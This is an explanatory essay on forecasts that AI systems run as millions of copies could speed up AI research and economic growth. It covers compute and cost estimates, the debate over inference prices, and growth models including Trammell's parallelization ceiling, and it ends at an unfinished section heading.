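# An economy of many AI copies that improves itself: assumptions and objections

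## What the scenario says and what it assumes

The many-copies scenario is a forecast of what happens once an AI system can do most of the mental work that people now do for pay. Software is easy to duplicate, so the owner of such a system could run a very large number of copies at once. Some copies would earn money across the economy. Others would work on improving AI, and each improvement would let the owner run more copies, or more capable ones, which would then look for further improvements. People disagree about how much work the copies would get done, though few dispute that software is easy to copy.

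The scenario centres on a *model*, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, which a developer sets by training. A *copy* is one running session of a trained model, and all copies of a model share the same weights. An *agent* is a copy that works towards a goal in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. All of this takes *compute*, or computing capacity. An AI company has to divide its limited compute among making new models (training compute), running copies of the models it has (inference compute) and testing research ideas (experimental compute).

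### One turn of the loop

Training a model is slow and expensive, but the developer does it only once and can then run copies of the model on the same machines. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay he wrote as chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, Dario Amodei estimates that the computing clusters he expected by about 2027 could run millions of copies. Each copy would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could do unrelated jobs or collaborate as people do, perhaps with extra training for groups that specialise.

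The owner then splits the copies between paid work and AI research. Paid work earns money to buy chips, which run more copies. Research can raise *algorithmic efficiency*, so that a given level of capability takes less compute, or produce a more capable model. Either way, the next round starts with a stronger workforce.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a million copies work as AI researchers, and after a year they find a way to do the same work with half the compute. The same chips now run two million copies. The pace from there depends on how long two million copies take to halve the compute again. If they take six months, and four million then take three, infinitely many halvings fit within two years of the start on paper, so some physical limit would have to stop the process. If each halving is enough harder than the last that it still takes a year with twice as many copies, efficiency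 doubles annually, which is fast but steady. If each halving takes three times as long as the last, progress keeps slowing.

### Why copying is unlike hiring

A developer pays to train an AI model once, and every copy starts work with everything the model learned. A hospital that wants a second surgeon as good as its best one has to find someone else who has spent many years in school and training, and that person will have different strengths.

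AI copies could also work far more hours than people. The independent researcher Carl Shulman points out in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, that a copy does not sleep, take holidays, or spend decades in education and retirement. If it spends all 8,760 hours of the year on work that pays $100 an hour, its output is worth close to a million dollars at today's wages.

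Copies with the same weights share blind spots as well as skills, so ten copies checking a calculation may all miss the same error, whereas ten accountants probably would not. Whatever a copy works out during a session stays in that session unless the copy leaves notes for the others or the developer retrains the model.

### Two loops that can come apart

In the *research loop*, better AI does more AI research, which makes better AI. In principle this could happen inside a single company, on chips it already owned, before it had sold anything. In the longer *economic loop*, AI raises income, income pays for more compute and data, and these make better AI. This loop involves customers, chip factories and power stations. *Ascended Economy?*, a Slate Star Codex blog post, sketches how a firm might enter it. A battery maker replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots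 and its chief executive with business-running software, and each decision makes sense to a shareholder who wants profit.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) warns against confusing the thesis of an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs smarter AI, with that of a general economic speed-up. The two are easy to confuse because both produce a graph that bends upwards. The economist William Nordhaus examines the economic thesis under the label "Singularity". He describes computation and AI growing rapidly until they cross some boundary, after which economic growth accelerates sharply.

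Either loop could run without the other. A laboratory might keep building better AI that customers are slow to adopt and regulators are slow to approve. Or the economy might come to contain many AI copies, none of them smarter than the first.

### How the idea developed

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) described the research loop. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a little more money. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an explosive development in science to follow, far faster than any before it.

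Good also wrote that linked machines could act as one, whereas human committees have to rely on speech. In a footnote he wondered whether a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, much as firms and countries can be too large, though he thought other explanations fit the evidence better. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

I. J. Good's later paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), contains the passage that most later writers start from. It defines an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make".

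As Yudkowsky summarises it, the 1998 model by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is about emulations of scanned human brains, or "ems". Once a computer can run an em, buying computers is in effect buying skilled workers, so capital turns freely into labour. The world economy in the model then doubles in a matter of months, even though no em is smarter than a person.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long series of blog posts from late 2008 in which the two debated very fast self-improvement, which they called "foom". Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its own tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself, and plans to emerge one day and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose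 team pioneered the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in the 1960s, partly to get better at building such things. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that making a tool effective takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

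Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's team lacked the crucial ability, because human inventors can improve their tools, writing and scientific methods but not their own brains. An AI that could rewrite its own design would be improving the inventor too, and he saw no reason to expect past growth rates to apply to that. Hanson objected that being able to change one's own design does not mean knowing how to improve it. He also pointed out that the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry raised growth rates by similar amounts, which he would not expect if changes to the thinker mattered far more than other changes.

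Shulman's guest post for the same debate is the closest thing in the book to the many-copies scenario. He describes a project that has just got a brain emulation running for less than a skilled worker's wage. The cheapest way for the project to add staff is to copy one of its emulated engineers. The copy can quickly learn whatever the engineer does not know, and then be copied in turn. From that point, the project is limited by hardware rather than by a shortage of experts. Shulman added that steady growth would be something of a coincidence, because self-improvement would be very slow with much less hardware than steady growth requires, and explosive with ten times more.

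By 2013 Yudkowsky was sorting the rival positions by the return they expected on reinvested thinking. He borrowed the letter *k* from reactor physics, where it stands for the number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If *k* is below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle" in which millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only slightly more than one, and people remain the cheaper way to do most skilled thinking. If *k* is a little above one, AI takes over a growing share of the world's mental work and growth speeds up gradually (he attributes roughly this view to Hanson). If *k* is far above one, a single system improves itself so quickly that it does not have to wait for new chip factories.

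In the 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman combined both loops. He said cheap mental labour would speed up invention and also remove the human bottleneck on physical industry, because AI-controlled robots could staff factories, which are worth less without workers. His calculation for the economic loop starts with a leading AI chip, which cost about $30,000 and which he thinks has raw computing power close to that of a human brain. If software could make such a chip as productive as a $100-an-hour professional, the chip would earn back its price in 300 hours. Shulman concedes that chips would cost more in a rush to expand, because their makers would have to recover the cost of new plants in about a year instead of many, but he thinks the gap between a chip's price and its earnings is wide enough to absorb the increase. He expects the world economy to double in well under a year, compared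 with about every 15 years now. If solar panels eventually caught 5 to 10 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and computers matched the brain's energy use of 20 watts, there would be enough energy to run about 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI for every living person.

Amodei's picture is the best known outside the field, probably because he summed it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. He rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little, and he expects the outcome to vary by field. He repeated the definition almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported his new image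 for it, a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

### Some economics

Most of the argument about these pictures uses a few terms from economics.

*Elasticity* is the percentage change in a result when one input rises by one per cent. If a café opens one per cent longer and sells half a per cent more coffee, the elasticity of its sales with respect to opening hours is 0.5. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that each doubling of the world's compute has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about one-fifth of a doubling. That is an elasticity of about 0.2, so revenue grew by only about 15 per cent each time compute doubled. He expects the elasticity to rise to one or more as AI becomes capable of more kinds of work.

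*Diminishing returns* set in when each further unit of an input adds less than the one before. The fifth bag of fertiliser on a vegetable bed, for example, adds far less than the first. Shulman uses diminishing returns to explain the low elasticity of the past. Computers took over arithmetic from clerks who did it by hand, and the world now does billions of times as much of it, but nobody earns billions of times the clerks' wages from it, because the rest of the economy did not grow to match.

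Two inputs are *complements* when a shortage of one limits the use of the other, like a torch and its batteries. They are *substitutes* when more of one can make up for less of the other, like butter and oil in a frying pan. In Amodei's example of complements, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He suggests asking what else runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

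### The five premises

For the scenario to unfold as its proponents describe, five things have to be true.

1. A copy's work costs less than a person's. The comparison has to be for the same job done equally well, so it includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking the result.

2. Work can be divided among copies and recombined. A hundred translators can take a chapter each and somebody can stitch the book together afterwards. Other work contains *serial steps*, which cannot start until earlier work has finished, however many workers are waiting. Good's footnote about brains and firms that grow too large to organise belongs here as well.

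3. Added research effort outruns the growing difficulty of new ideas. In the invented example above, this is the difference between a second halving that takes six months and one that takes three years.

4. Experiments, data and physical inputs do not hold progress back. This could be true because clever thinking can stand in for them, or because their supply grows fast enough to keep up.

5. Skill at AI research carries over to the wider economy. AI research happens largely on computers, and its results are often quick to measure. Much other work depends on local knowledge, on trust or on somebody being in the room.

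Some of these premises matter more to one loop than to the other. If only premise 5 were false, the research loop could still run, but it would produce superb AI researchers that few other employers could use, and the money for more chips would have to come from investors instead of customers. If only premise 3 were false, the economic loop could continue without much help from research. Income would buy chips to run more copies of much the same model, and growth would look more like Hanson's economy of ems than Good's intelligence explosion. If premise 1 were false, both loops would suffer, because an owner who could hire people for less would have little reason to run the copies.

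## How many copies could run, and what they would cost

Premise 1, that a copy's work costs less than a person's, is the easiest of the five to check with arithmetic. The number of copies comes from a single division:

copies running at once = inference compute available ÷ compute per copy

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. To write one token, a model does roughly two arithmetic operations for each weight it uses. A model that uses 100 billion weights at a time and writes 50 tokens a second therefore needs about 10 trillion operations a second. A data centre that delivers 100 quintillion useful operations a second could run ten million copies of it.

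A model takes roughly two operations per weight to write a token. Training takes roughly six for every token the model reads, because the developer's software also has to work out how to adjust each weight. So the chips that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could write three times as many, 45 trillion, in the next 100 days, or about 5 million a second. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, that is enough for about 100,000 copies. The model's size doesn't affect this number, because a model ten times larger needs ten times as many chips to train in the same time, and those chips can then run the same number of copies. Training on more data in the same time raises the number, since it takes more chips.

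Real clusters run fewer copies than this, mainly because of memory. The copies share their weights, but each needs its own store of the text it has read (the KV cache), which grows as the job goes on. A chip can process many tokens of a training text at once, but a copy writes its tokens one at a time, so the chip is idle much of the time while data arrives from memory.

### Published counts

Much of the public data on chips and prices comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its paper *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI could have deployed about 7 million digital workers in 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch estimates that OpenAI then had computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a yardstick, and used about 44 per cent of it to run models for users. Epoch calculated from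 that hardware and ChatGPT's message counts that GPT-5 produced around 19 trillion tokens a day.

Converting tokens into a number of workers is much harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and by that measure OpenAI had 80 million digital workers. But METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, had found that GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch also divided OpenAI's compute by a common estimate of the brain's computing power and got only about 100,000 workers. All three methods used the same hardware, so nearly all of the difference comes from what each one counts as a day's thinking.

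In *Compute as People*, Casey Milkweed uses chip time rather than comparisons with the brain, and estimates that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, the 4 million H100 equivalents that Nvidia had installed by the end of 2024 could replace at most 8 million people working at any moment, compared with roughly a billion knowledge workers worldwide. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the world's stock had passed 15 million by January 2026. At Milkweed's ratio, 15 million H100 equivalents could replace at most 30 million people.

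The newest estimate, from Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), is for the end of 2027. They use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip, because they think its supply limits how many chips the industry can make. They convert the shipments for 2025 to 2027 into a number of Nvidia GB300 chips, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can serve at once. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, those chips could run 33 to 171 million agents on the most capable models. Because agents work nights and weekends, they would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents.

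These are counts of sessions and hours, but an hour of an agent's time may produce nothing an employer would accept. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including two that topped its index of general capability, on its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee (Epoch AI, *Publications*).

Other estimates count copies that could do AI research as well as people can. The *Compute Forecast* published with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI, predicts that a leading company will have about a million superintelligent copies running at the end of 2027. Each would think 50 times as fast as a person, and together they would use only 6 per cent of the company's compute. This forecast depends on large gains in algorithmic efficiency during the same year, as well as on the supply of chips.

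Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) measures progress in *effective compute*, the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. It cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain in effective compute might give 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking 4 times faster and significantly more capable. In Forethought's illustration, 30,000 AI systems as good as top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, become 30 million superintelligent ones at 120 times human speed. The increases in number and speed account for a factor of 4,000, and the remaining factor of 250 presumably goes toward making each copy more capable. An owner who mainly wanted more copies could divide the gain differently. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and does not put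 much faith in its specific numbers.

*Counting AGIs*, a review of estimates of how many copies could run, notes that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers have driven recent AI progress, so a similar or larger number of human-level copies should speed it up substantially. Nearly every published estimate is at least that high. The copies would have to number in the hundreds of millions to have as large an effect on the wider economy.

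### What an hour costs

If an agent writes 50 tokens a second without a pause, it writes 180,000 tokens an hour, which cost $3.60 if the model's developer charges $20 per million output tokens. Agents read far more than they write, because at each step the model has to process the instructions, the files and its own earlier steps. If the agent reads 20 input tokens for every token it writes, at $4 per million, the reading adds $14.40, for a total of $18 an hour. A million copies running all year would then cost about $158 billion.

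That assumes the customer pays full price for every token the agent reads again. Providers can keep already-processed text in memory (*caching*) and charge much less for it. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, more than 85 per cent of agents' tokens came from cached prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. One consultancy found that re-reading made up 96 per cent of its own agents' input. The table shows the cost with each of those shares applied to the input, assuming a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price.

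| Assumption | Cost per agent-hour | A million copies for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | $3.60 | $32 billion |
| 20 input tokens per output token, no caching | $18.00 | $158 billion |
| 20 input tokens per output token, 85% cached | $6.98 | $61 billion |
| 100 input tokens per output token, no caching | $75.60 | $662 billion |
| 100 input tokens per output token, 96% cached | $13.39 | $117 billion |

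Most of these agents cost less per hour than a software engineer, whose time Epoch AI puts at $50 to $100 an hour, but they may need more or less than an hour to do an hour of human work. METR's tests of GPT-5 suggest that a task that takes a person an hour takes the agent between 100,000 and a million output tokens. If so, an agent at this speed needs between 33 minutes and five and a half hours. At $18 an hour the task costs $10 to $100, so the agent may be no cheaper than the engineer. With 85 per cent of the input cached, the task costs about $4 to $39. Epoch's estimate for the same tasks is $1 to $10, because it uses a lower price of $10 per million output tokens and leaves out the cost of input tokens.

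If half of all attempts fail and the agent starts again each time, the cost per finished task doubles. Someone also has to check for failures. If an engineer paid $100 an hour spends 15 minutes checking the result, the check costs $25, which is often more than the tokens cost. Premise 1 is therefore best supported for work that a computer can check by itself, such as code with automated tests.

All these figures use list prices, which include any margin the developer charges. A developer that runs its own copies pays only for chips, buildings, power and staff. Assuming an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, Milkweed's half-hour of chip time makes an expert hour cost $1.25. But if the developer is short of chips, each copy it runs for itself displaces a paying customer, so the true cost is the lost revenue.

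Prices could rise as well as fall. If copies could do almost any office job and chips were scarce, customers would bid for them until an hour of a copy's time cost nearly as much as the work was worth. Owners would then profit greatly, and customers would save very little. Li and Bye instead assume that today's prices hold, and find that selling a fifth of the projected compute would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Divided among a fifth of their agents, that is between $9 and $92 per agent-hour, depending on how the high and low estimates of revenue and agent numbers are paired. They think the industry's revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year, so demand would have to grow even faster to keep that many agents busy at that price.

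### Cheaper tokens and dearer tasks

The price of a fixed level of performance has dropped extremely fast. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell by a factor of more than ten between April 2023 and March 2025. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI later found that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 a year. Electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never became cheaper that fast.

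A lower price per token doesn't always make a job cheaper. If the price halves but the model uses ten times as many tokens, the job costs five times as much. Failed attempts also add to the cost. If each attempt costs $2 and one in four succeeds, a finished job costs $8 on average. Estimates of how fast this average, called the *cost of pass*, is falling vary widely by test. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) cites a 24.5-fold fall per year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only a 3.23-fold fall per year on the harder AIME 2024 exam.

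Gundlach and colleagues also find that the price of running frontier models has risen 3- to 18-fold per year. Last year's ability gets cheaper, but the newest models are bigger and write much more before they answer. Customers are also giving models longer jobs. Quartz (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that coding agents use 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and code reasoning.

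### Ord's objection and Epoch's reply

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It has grown exponentially for years. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an "hourly" cost for AI, which is the price of having a model do a task at its time horizon divided by the hours a person would need for it. If the horizon and the cost of a run both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same and AI remains as competitive with people as it was. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, the record-setting systems show what is possible but not what is practical.

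Ord read the costs off a METR chart that plots task length against money spent. A human engineer cost about $120 an hour at best. The cheapest hourly rates for the AI agents ran from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Near the limit of what each model could do, the rates were much higher:

- Grok 4 went from 40 cents an hour at its cheapest to $13 where its performance levelled off.
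- GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.
- o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, nearly three times the human rate, for work that fails half the time.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates, which Ord took as moderate evidence that part of METR's trend came from unsustainable spending. He cautioned that the chart covered few models, that METR had estimated the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models, and that their true costs might be several times lower.

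*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026), a reply to a post by Ord, mainly objects that every model in his cost comparison was among the best available on release, so the comparison could not show how much cheaper the same ability becomes later. To score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. Tokens from the newer model cost more, but the score still became about three times cheaper to reach in eight months. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of a given ability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

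Ord's related post was about reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. He argued that it mostly works by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so the user pays for the improvement with every use. From two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, he estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more of this training. Epoch agreed that the gains come largely through longer outputs. It did not trust the 10,000 figure, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, the charts had few data points, and better training methods can make the curve much steeper.

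On price, I think the reply mostly succeeds as an answer about delay, and leaves something of the objection standing.

If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, an hour of o3's work drops from $350 to between $35 and $70 after one year, and an hour of GPT-5's from $120 to between $12 and $24. A firm that can wait a year or two will usually get the work for less than a person charges. A firm using AI to improve AI may not be able to wait, because the work may always need the newest model, and the firm would then pay the first-year price in every round. If last year's model can run the tests and fix the code, cheaper copies can do much of the work. Epoch adds that prices may fall more slowly in future, since very small models may never make good general agents. It also says that small models that learn by imitating larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

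Whether a longer run is worth its cost also depends on the value of the longer task. If an employer could hire a person by the hour instead, a task twice as long would be worth twice as much, and a run that cost three times as much would be a bad deal. A contributor to *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* finds this implausibly simple. Somebody who needs a working program, for instance, may pay far more for the whole program than for the same number of hours of small repairs.

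### Chips, memory and power

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Jason Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents grew faster because the newer chips have more and faster memory and better links between them.

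Li's figure is the hardware's theoretical capacity. When Epoch checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 produced about half the calculated output, according to the Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch also expects the growth to slow. Replacing an H200 with a GB300 multiplied agent capacity per chip by 8, but Nvidia's next generation should multiply it by only about 2.2.

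One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a surge in orders cannot easily go to other manufacturers. Memory is also scarce, and providers need it to cache old text so that re-reading it is cheap. The memory maker Micron expects shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028, Tom's Hardware reports. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

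Power sets another limit. The 15 million H100 equivalents that existed in January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. With Milkweed's ratio, that is at least 330 watts for each working expert, compared with 20 for a human brain. A hundred million such experts would need 33 gigawatts, or more than 30 of today's largest data centres, which Epoch AI estimates use close to a gigawatt each. Newer chips should need much less power per expert. NVIDIA claims that its GB300 systems run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, though that is the company's own best-case figure.

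A single developer's AI compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if the developer takes a larger share. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Going from a quarter to all of it would quadruple their compute once, and after that it could grow only as fast as the chip factories allow.

### Running copies or running experiments

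Suppose a company uses 44 per cent of its compute for inference, as Epoch estimates OpenAI did in 2025, and decides to run twice as many copies on the same chips. Inference then takes 88 per cent, and the share left for training and experiments falls from 56 per cent to 12. The company has twice as many researchers but about a fifth as much compute to test their ideas.

This is why Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects to the common assumption that a company will train a digital researcher on a large cluster and then fill the same cluster with millions of copies. A company trying to improve itself would have other uses for those chips. The *Compute Forecast* for *AI 2027*, for instance, assigns 35 per cent of the company's compute to experiments and 20 per cent to generating training data, several times what the million research copies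 receive.

In Forethought's illustration, the number of copies grows 1,000-fold and each copy thinks four times faster, while experimental compute stays fixed. Each copy therefore has 1/4,000 as much experimental compute for each hour of its thinking. How much this would slow research depends on how far good judgement about which experiments to run can make up for running fewer of them.

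## Growth models of AI improving AI

Premise 3 requires added research effort to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Most models of the research loop represent this relationship with an equation that the economist Chad Jones published in 1995 to model growth in whole economies with human researchers.

### The growth equation

Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R research effort. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units,

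rate of improvement in A = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) represents the parallelization penalty. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice the progress. Economists usually put it below 1 because some researchers try the same idea or wait for one another. The exponent β (beta) represents how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and it is larger where easy gains run out sooner.

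Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

With a fixed research staff, the growth of A slows as A rises. For A to grow steadily, the staff has to keep growing, and A then grows λ/β times as fast as R. This ratio is *r*, the returns to research, and it is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the formula to the whole economy, where research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year and technology by about 1.25 per cent, which makes *r* about 0.3.

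Now suppose that copies do all the research on a fixed stock of compute. If efficiency doubles, twice as many copies can run, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A = A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and each gain in efficiency raises the growth rate. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls even though the copies keep multiplying. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this loop, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the same threshold.

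Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5. If the first doubling then takes 12 months, the second takes 10.4 months and the tenth takes 3.4 months, and A reaches infinity in the model after 7.7 years. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.67, the second doubling takes almost 15 months, and the tenth takes six and a half years.

The earlier invented example, in which the halvings of compute took a year, then six months, then three, is more extreme than either. It requires λ = 1 and β = 0, which means copies never duplicate each other's work and ideas never get harder to find.

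Because A measures efficiency, the equation describes growth in the number of copies, not in their intelligence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the copies could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### What a thousand copies add

At λ = 0.5, a thousand times as many copies make progress about 32 times as fast (1,000^0.5), and at λ = 0.7, about 126 times as fast. In both cases, enough copies can reach any speed.

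*Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer design, gives a very different answer. It divides a job into serial steps and work that any number of workers can share:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (serial share + shared part ÷ number of workers)

A project might take one copy 100 days, five of them spent on steps that must be done in sequence. A million copies could finish the other 95 days' work in about eight seconds, but the project would still take five days. When 5 per cent of the work is serial, adding copies can't speed up a project more than 20-fold.

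| Copies | Progress at λ = 0.5 | Progress at λ = 0.7 | Amdahl's law, 5% serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 5.0 times | 6.9 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 25 times | 17 times |
| 1,000 | 32 times | 126 times | 19.6 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 times | 16,000 times | 20 times |

With ten copies, Amdahl's law is the most optimistic of the three models. Research could therefore appear to divide very well in an experiment with a small team, but that result would be almost no evidence of how well it divides among a million copies.

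Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to science as a whole. If AI made 40 per cent of the work 90 times faster, science would go only about 65 per cent faster, because the other 60 per cent of the work would take as long as before. He calls this analysis simplistic. The economist Benjamin Jones uses similar factors in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

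Applying Amdahl's law requires assuming a serial share, which may change. Copies that think 30 times as fast would finish the five serial days in the example in four hours if those days are spent thinking. If the days are spent on a training run, faster thinking does not shorten them unless somebody also finds a quicker way to train.

### Trammell's ceiling

If a robot factory takes a year to double its productivity, the growth equation with λ = 0.5 implies that about 2.8 billion times the staff could double it in ten minutes. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Phil Trammell, 2026) uses a similar factory to argue that the equation must fail somewhere. Engineers have to find an improvement, build it and test it, usually several times over, and no number of today's engineers with today's tools could do that in ten minutes.

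Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds a limit:

effective effort = the smaller of raw research effort and the parallelization ceiling

The ceiling depends on what he calls *parallelization technology*, meaning whatever helps people or copies divide work and combine the results. An accurate simulator, for example, would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once. His example from AI is Anthropic's system for running teams of agents.

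Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ceiling is 100 times current effort and doubles every year, while raw effort grows eightfold a year. The ratio of effort to the ceiling then quadruples each year, so effort reaches the ceiling after about 3.3 years, when both are 1,000 times today's effort. A year later the copies can supply 8,000 times today's effort, but research can absorb only 2,000 times, so three-quarters of the copies add nothing.

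Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the ceiling never matters and the usual condition on r stands.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier advances, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

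In the growth equation, A measures both the technology and the number of copies. Suppose the ceiling gains θ (theta) doublings for each doubling of A. Once the ceiling binds, A grows at a rate of A^(θλ−β), which accelerates only if θ is above 1/r. With r at 1.5, the ceiling has to gain more than two-thirds of a doubling each time A doubles. With r at 1.1, it has to gain more than nine-tenths. If the returns to research are only just high enough for an explosion, a ceiling that grows even slightly more slowly than A prevents it.

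AI research has a ceiling for two reasons. First, experiments contain long chains of calculations in which each one needs the result of the last, so extra chips can run more chains but can't shorten any of them. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and choose different directions. They can't get around this by trying everything at once, because there are too many possibilities. Even if each weight could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and storing them all with today's technology would take a structure vastly larger than the visible universe.

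Trammell thinks that AI may coordinate much better than people do:

- New copies can start with the same information as the old ones, as well as the same weights, so they need no settling in.
- They can share code, experiment logs and other results in a form that every copy can read at once.
- They presumably won't be tempted to leave and start a rival company, as human researchers often are.
- Developers could eventually make the members of an AI team think more differently from one another than people do. Today's copies are much too alike, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer over quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

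He expects these advantages to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. In the invented example, a ceiling that starts at 100 times current effort limits growth after 3.3 years, while one that starts at 10,000 times limits it after 6.6 years. The delay would matter because copies could become far more capable in the extra years and find new ways to organise themselves.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Trammell with a milder version of the idea, in which λ would gradually fall because a growing population of AI researchers would take the most easily divided tasks first.

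None of this shows that the ceiling is low. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more in the past than any difficulty in using them. If so, historical data can suggest a value for λ below the ceiling without showing where the ceiling is. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

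### When copies can't do every task

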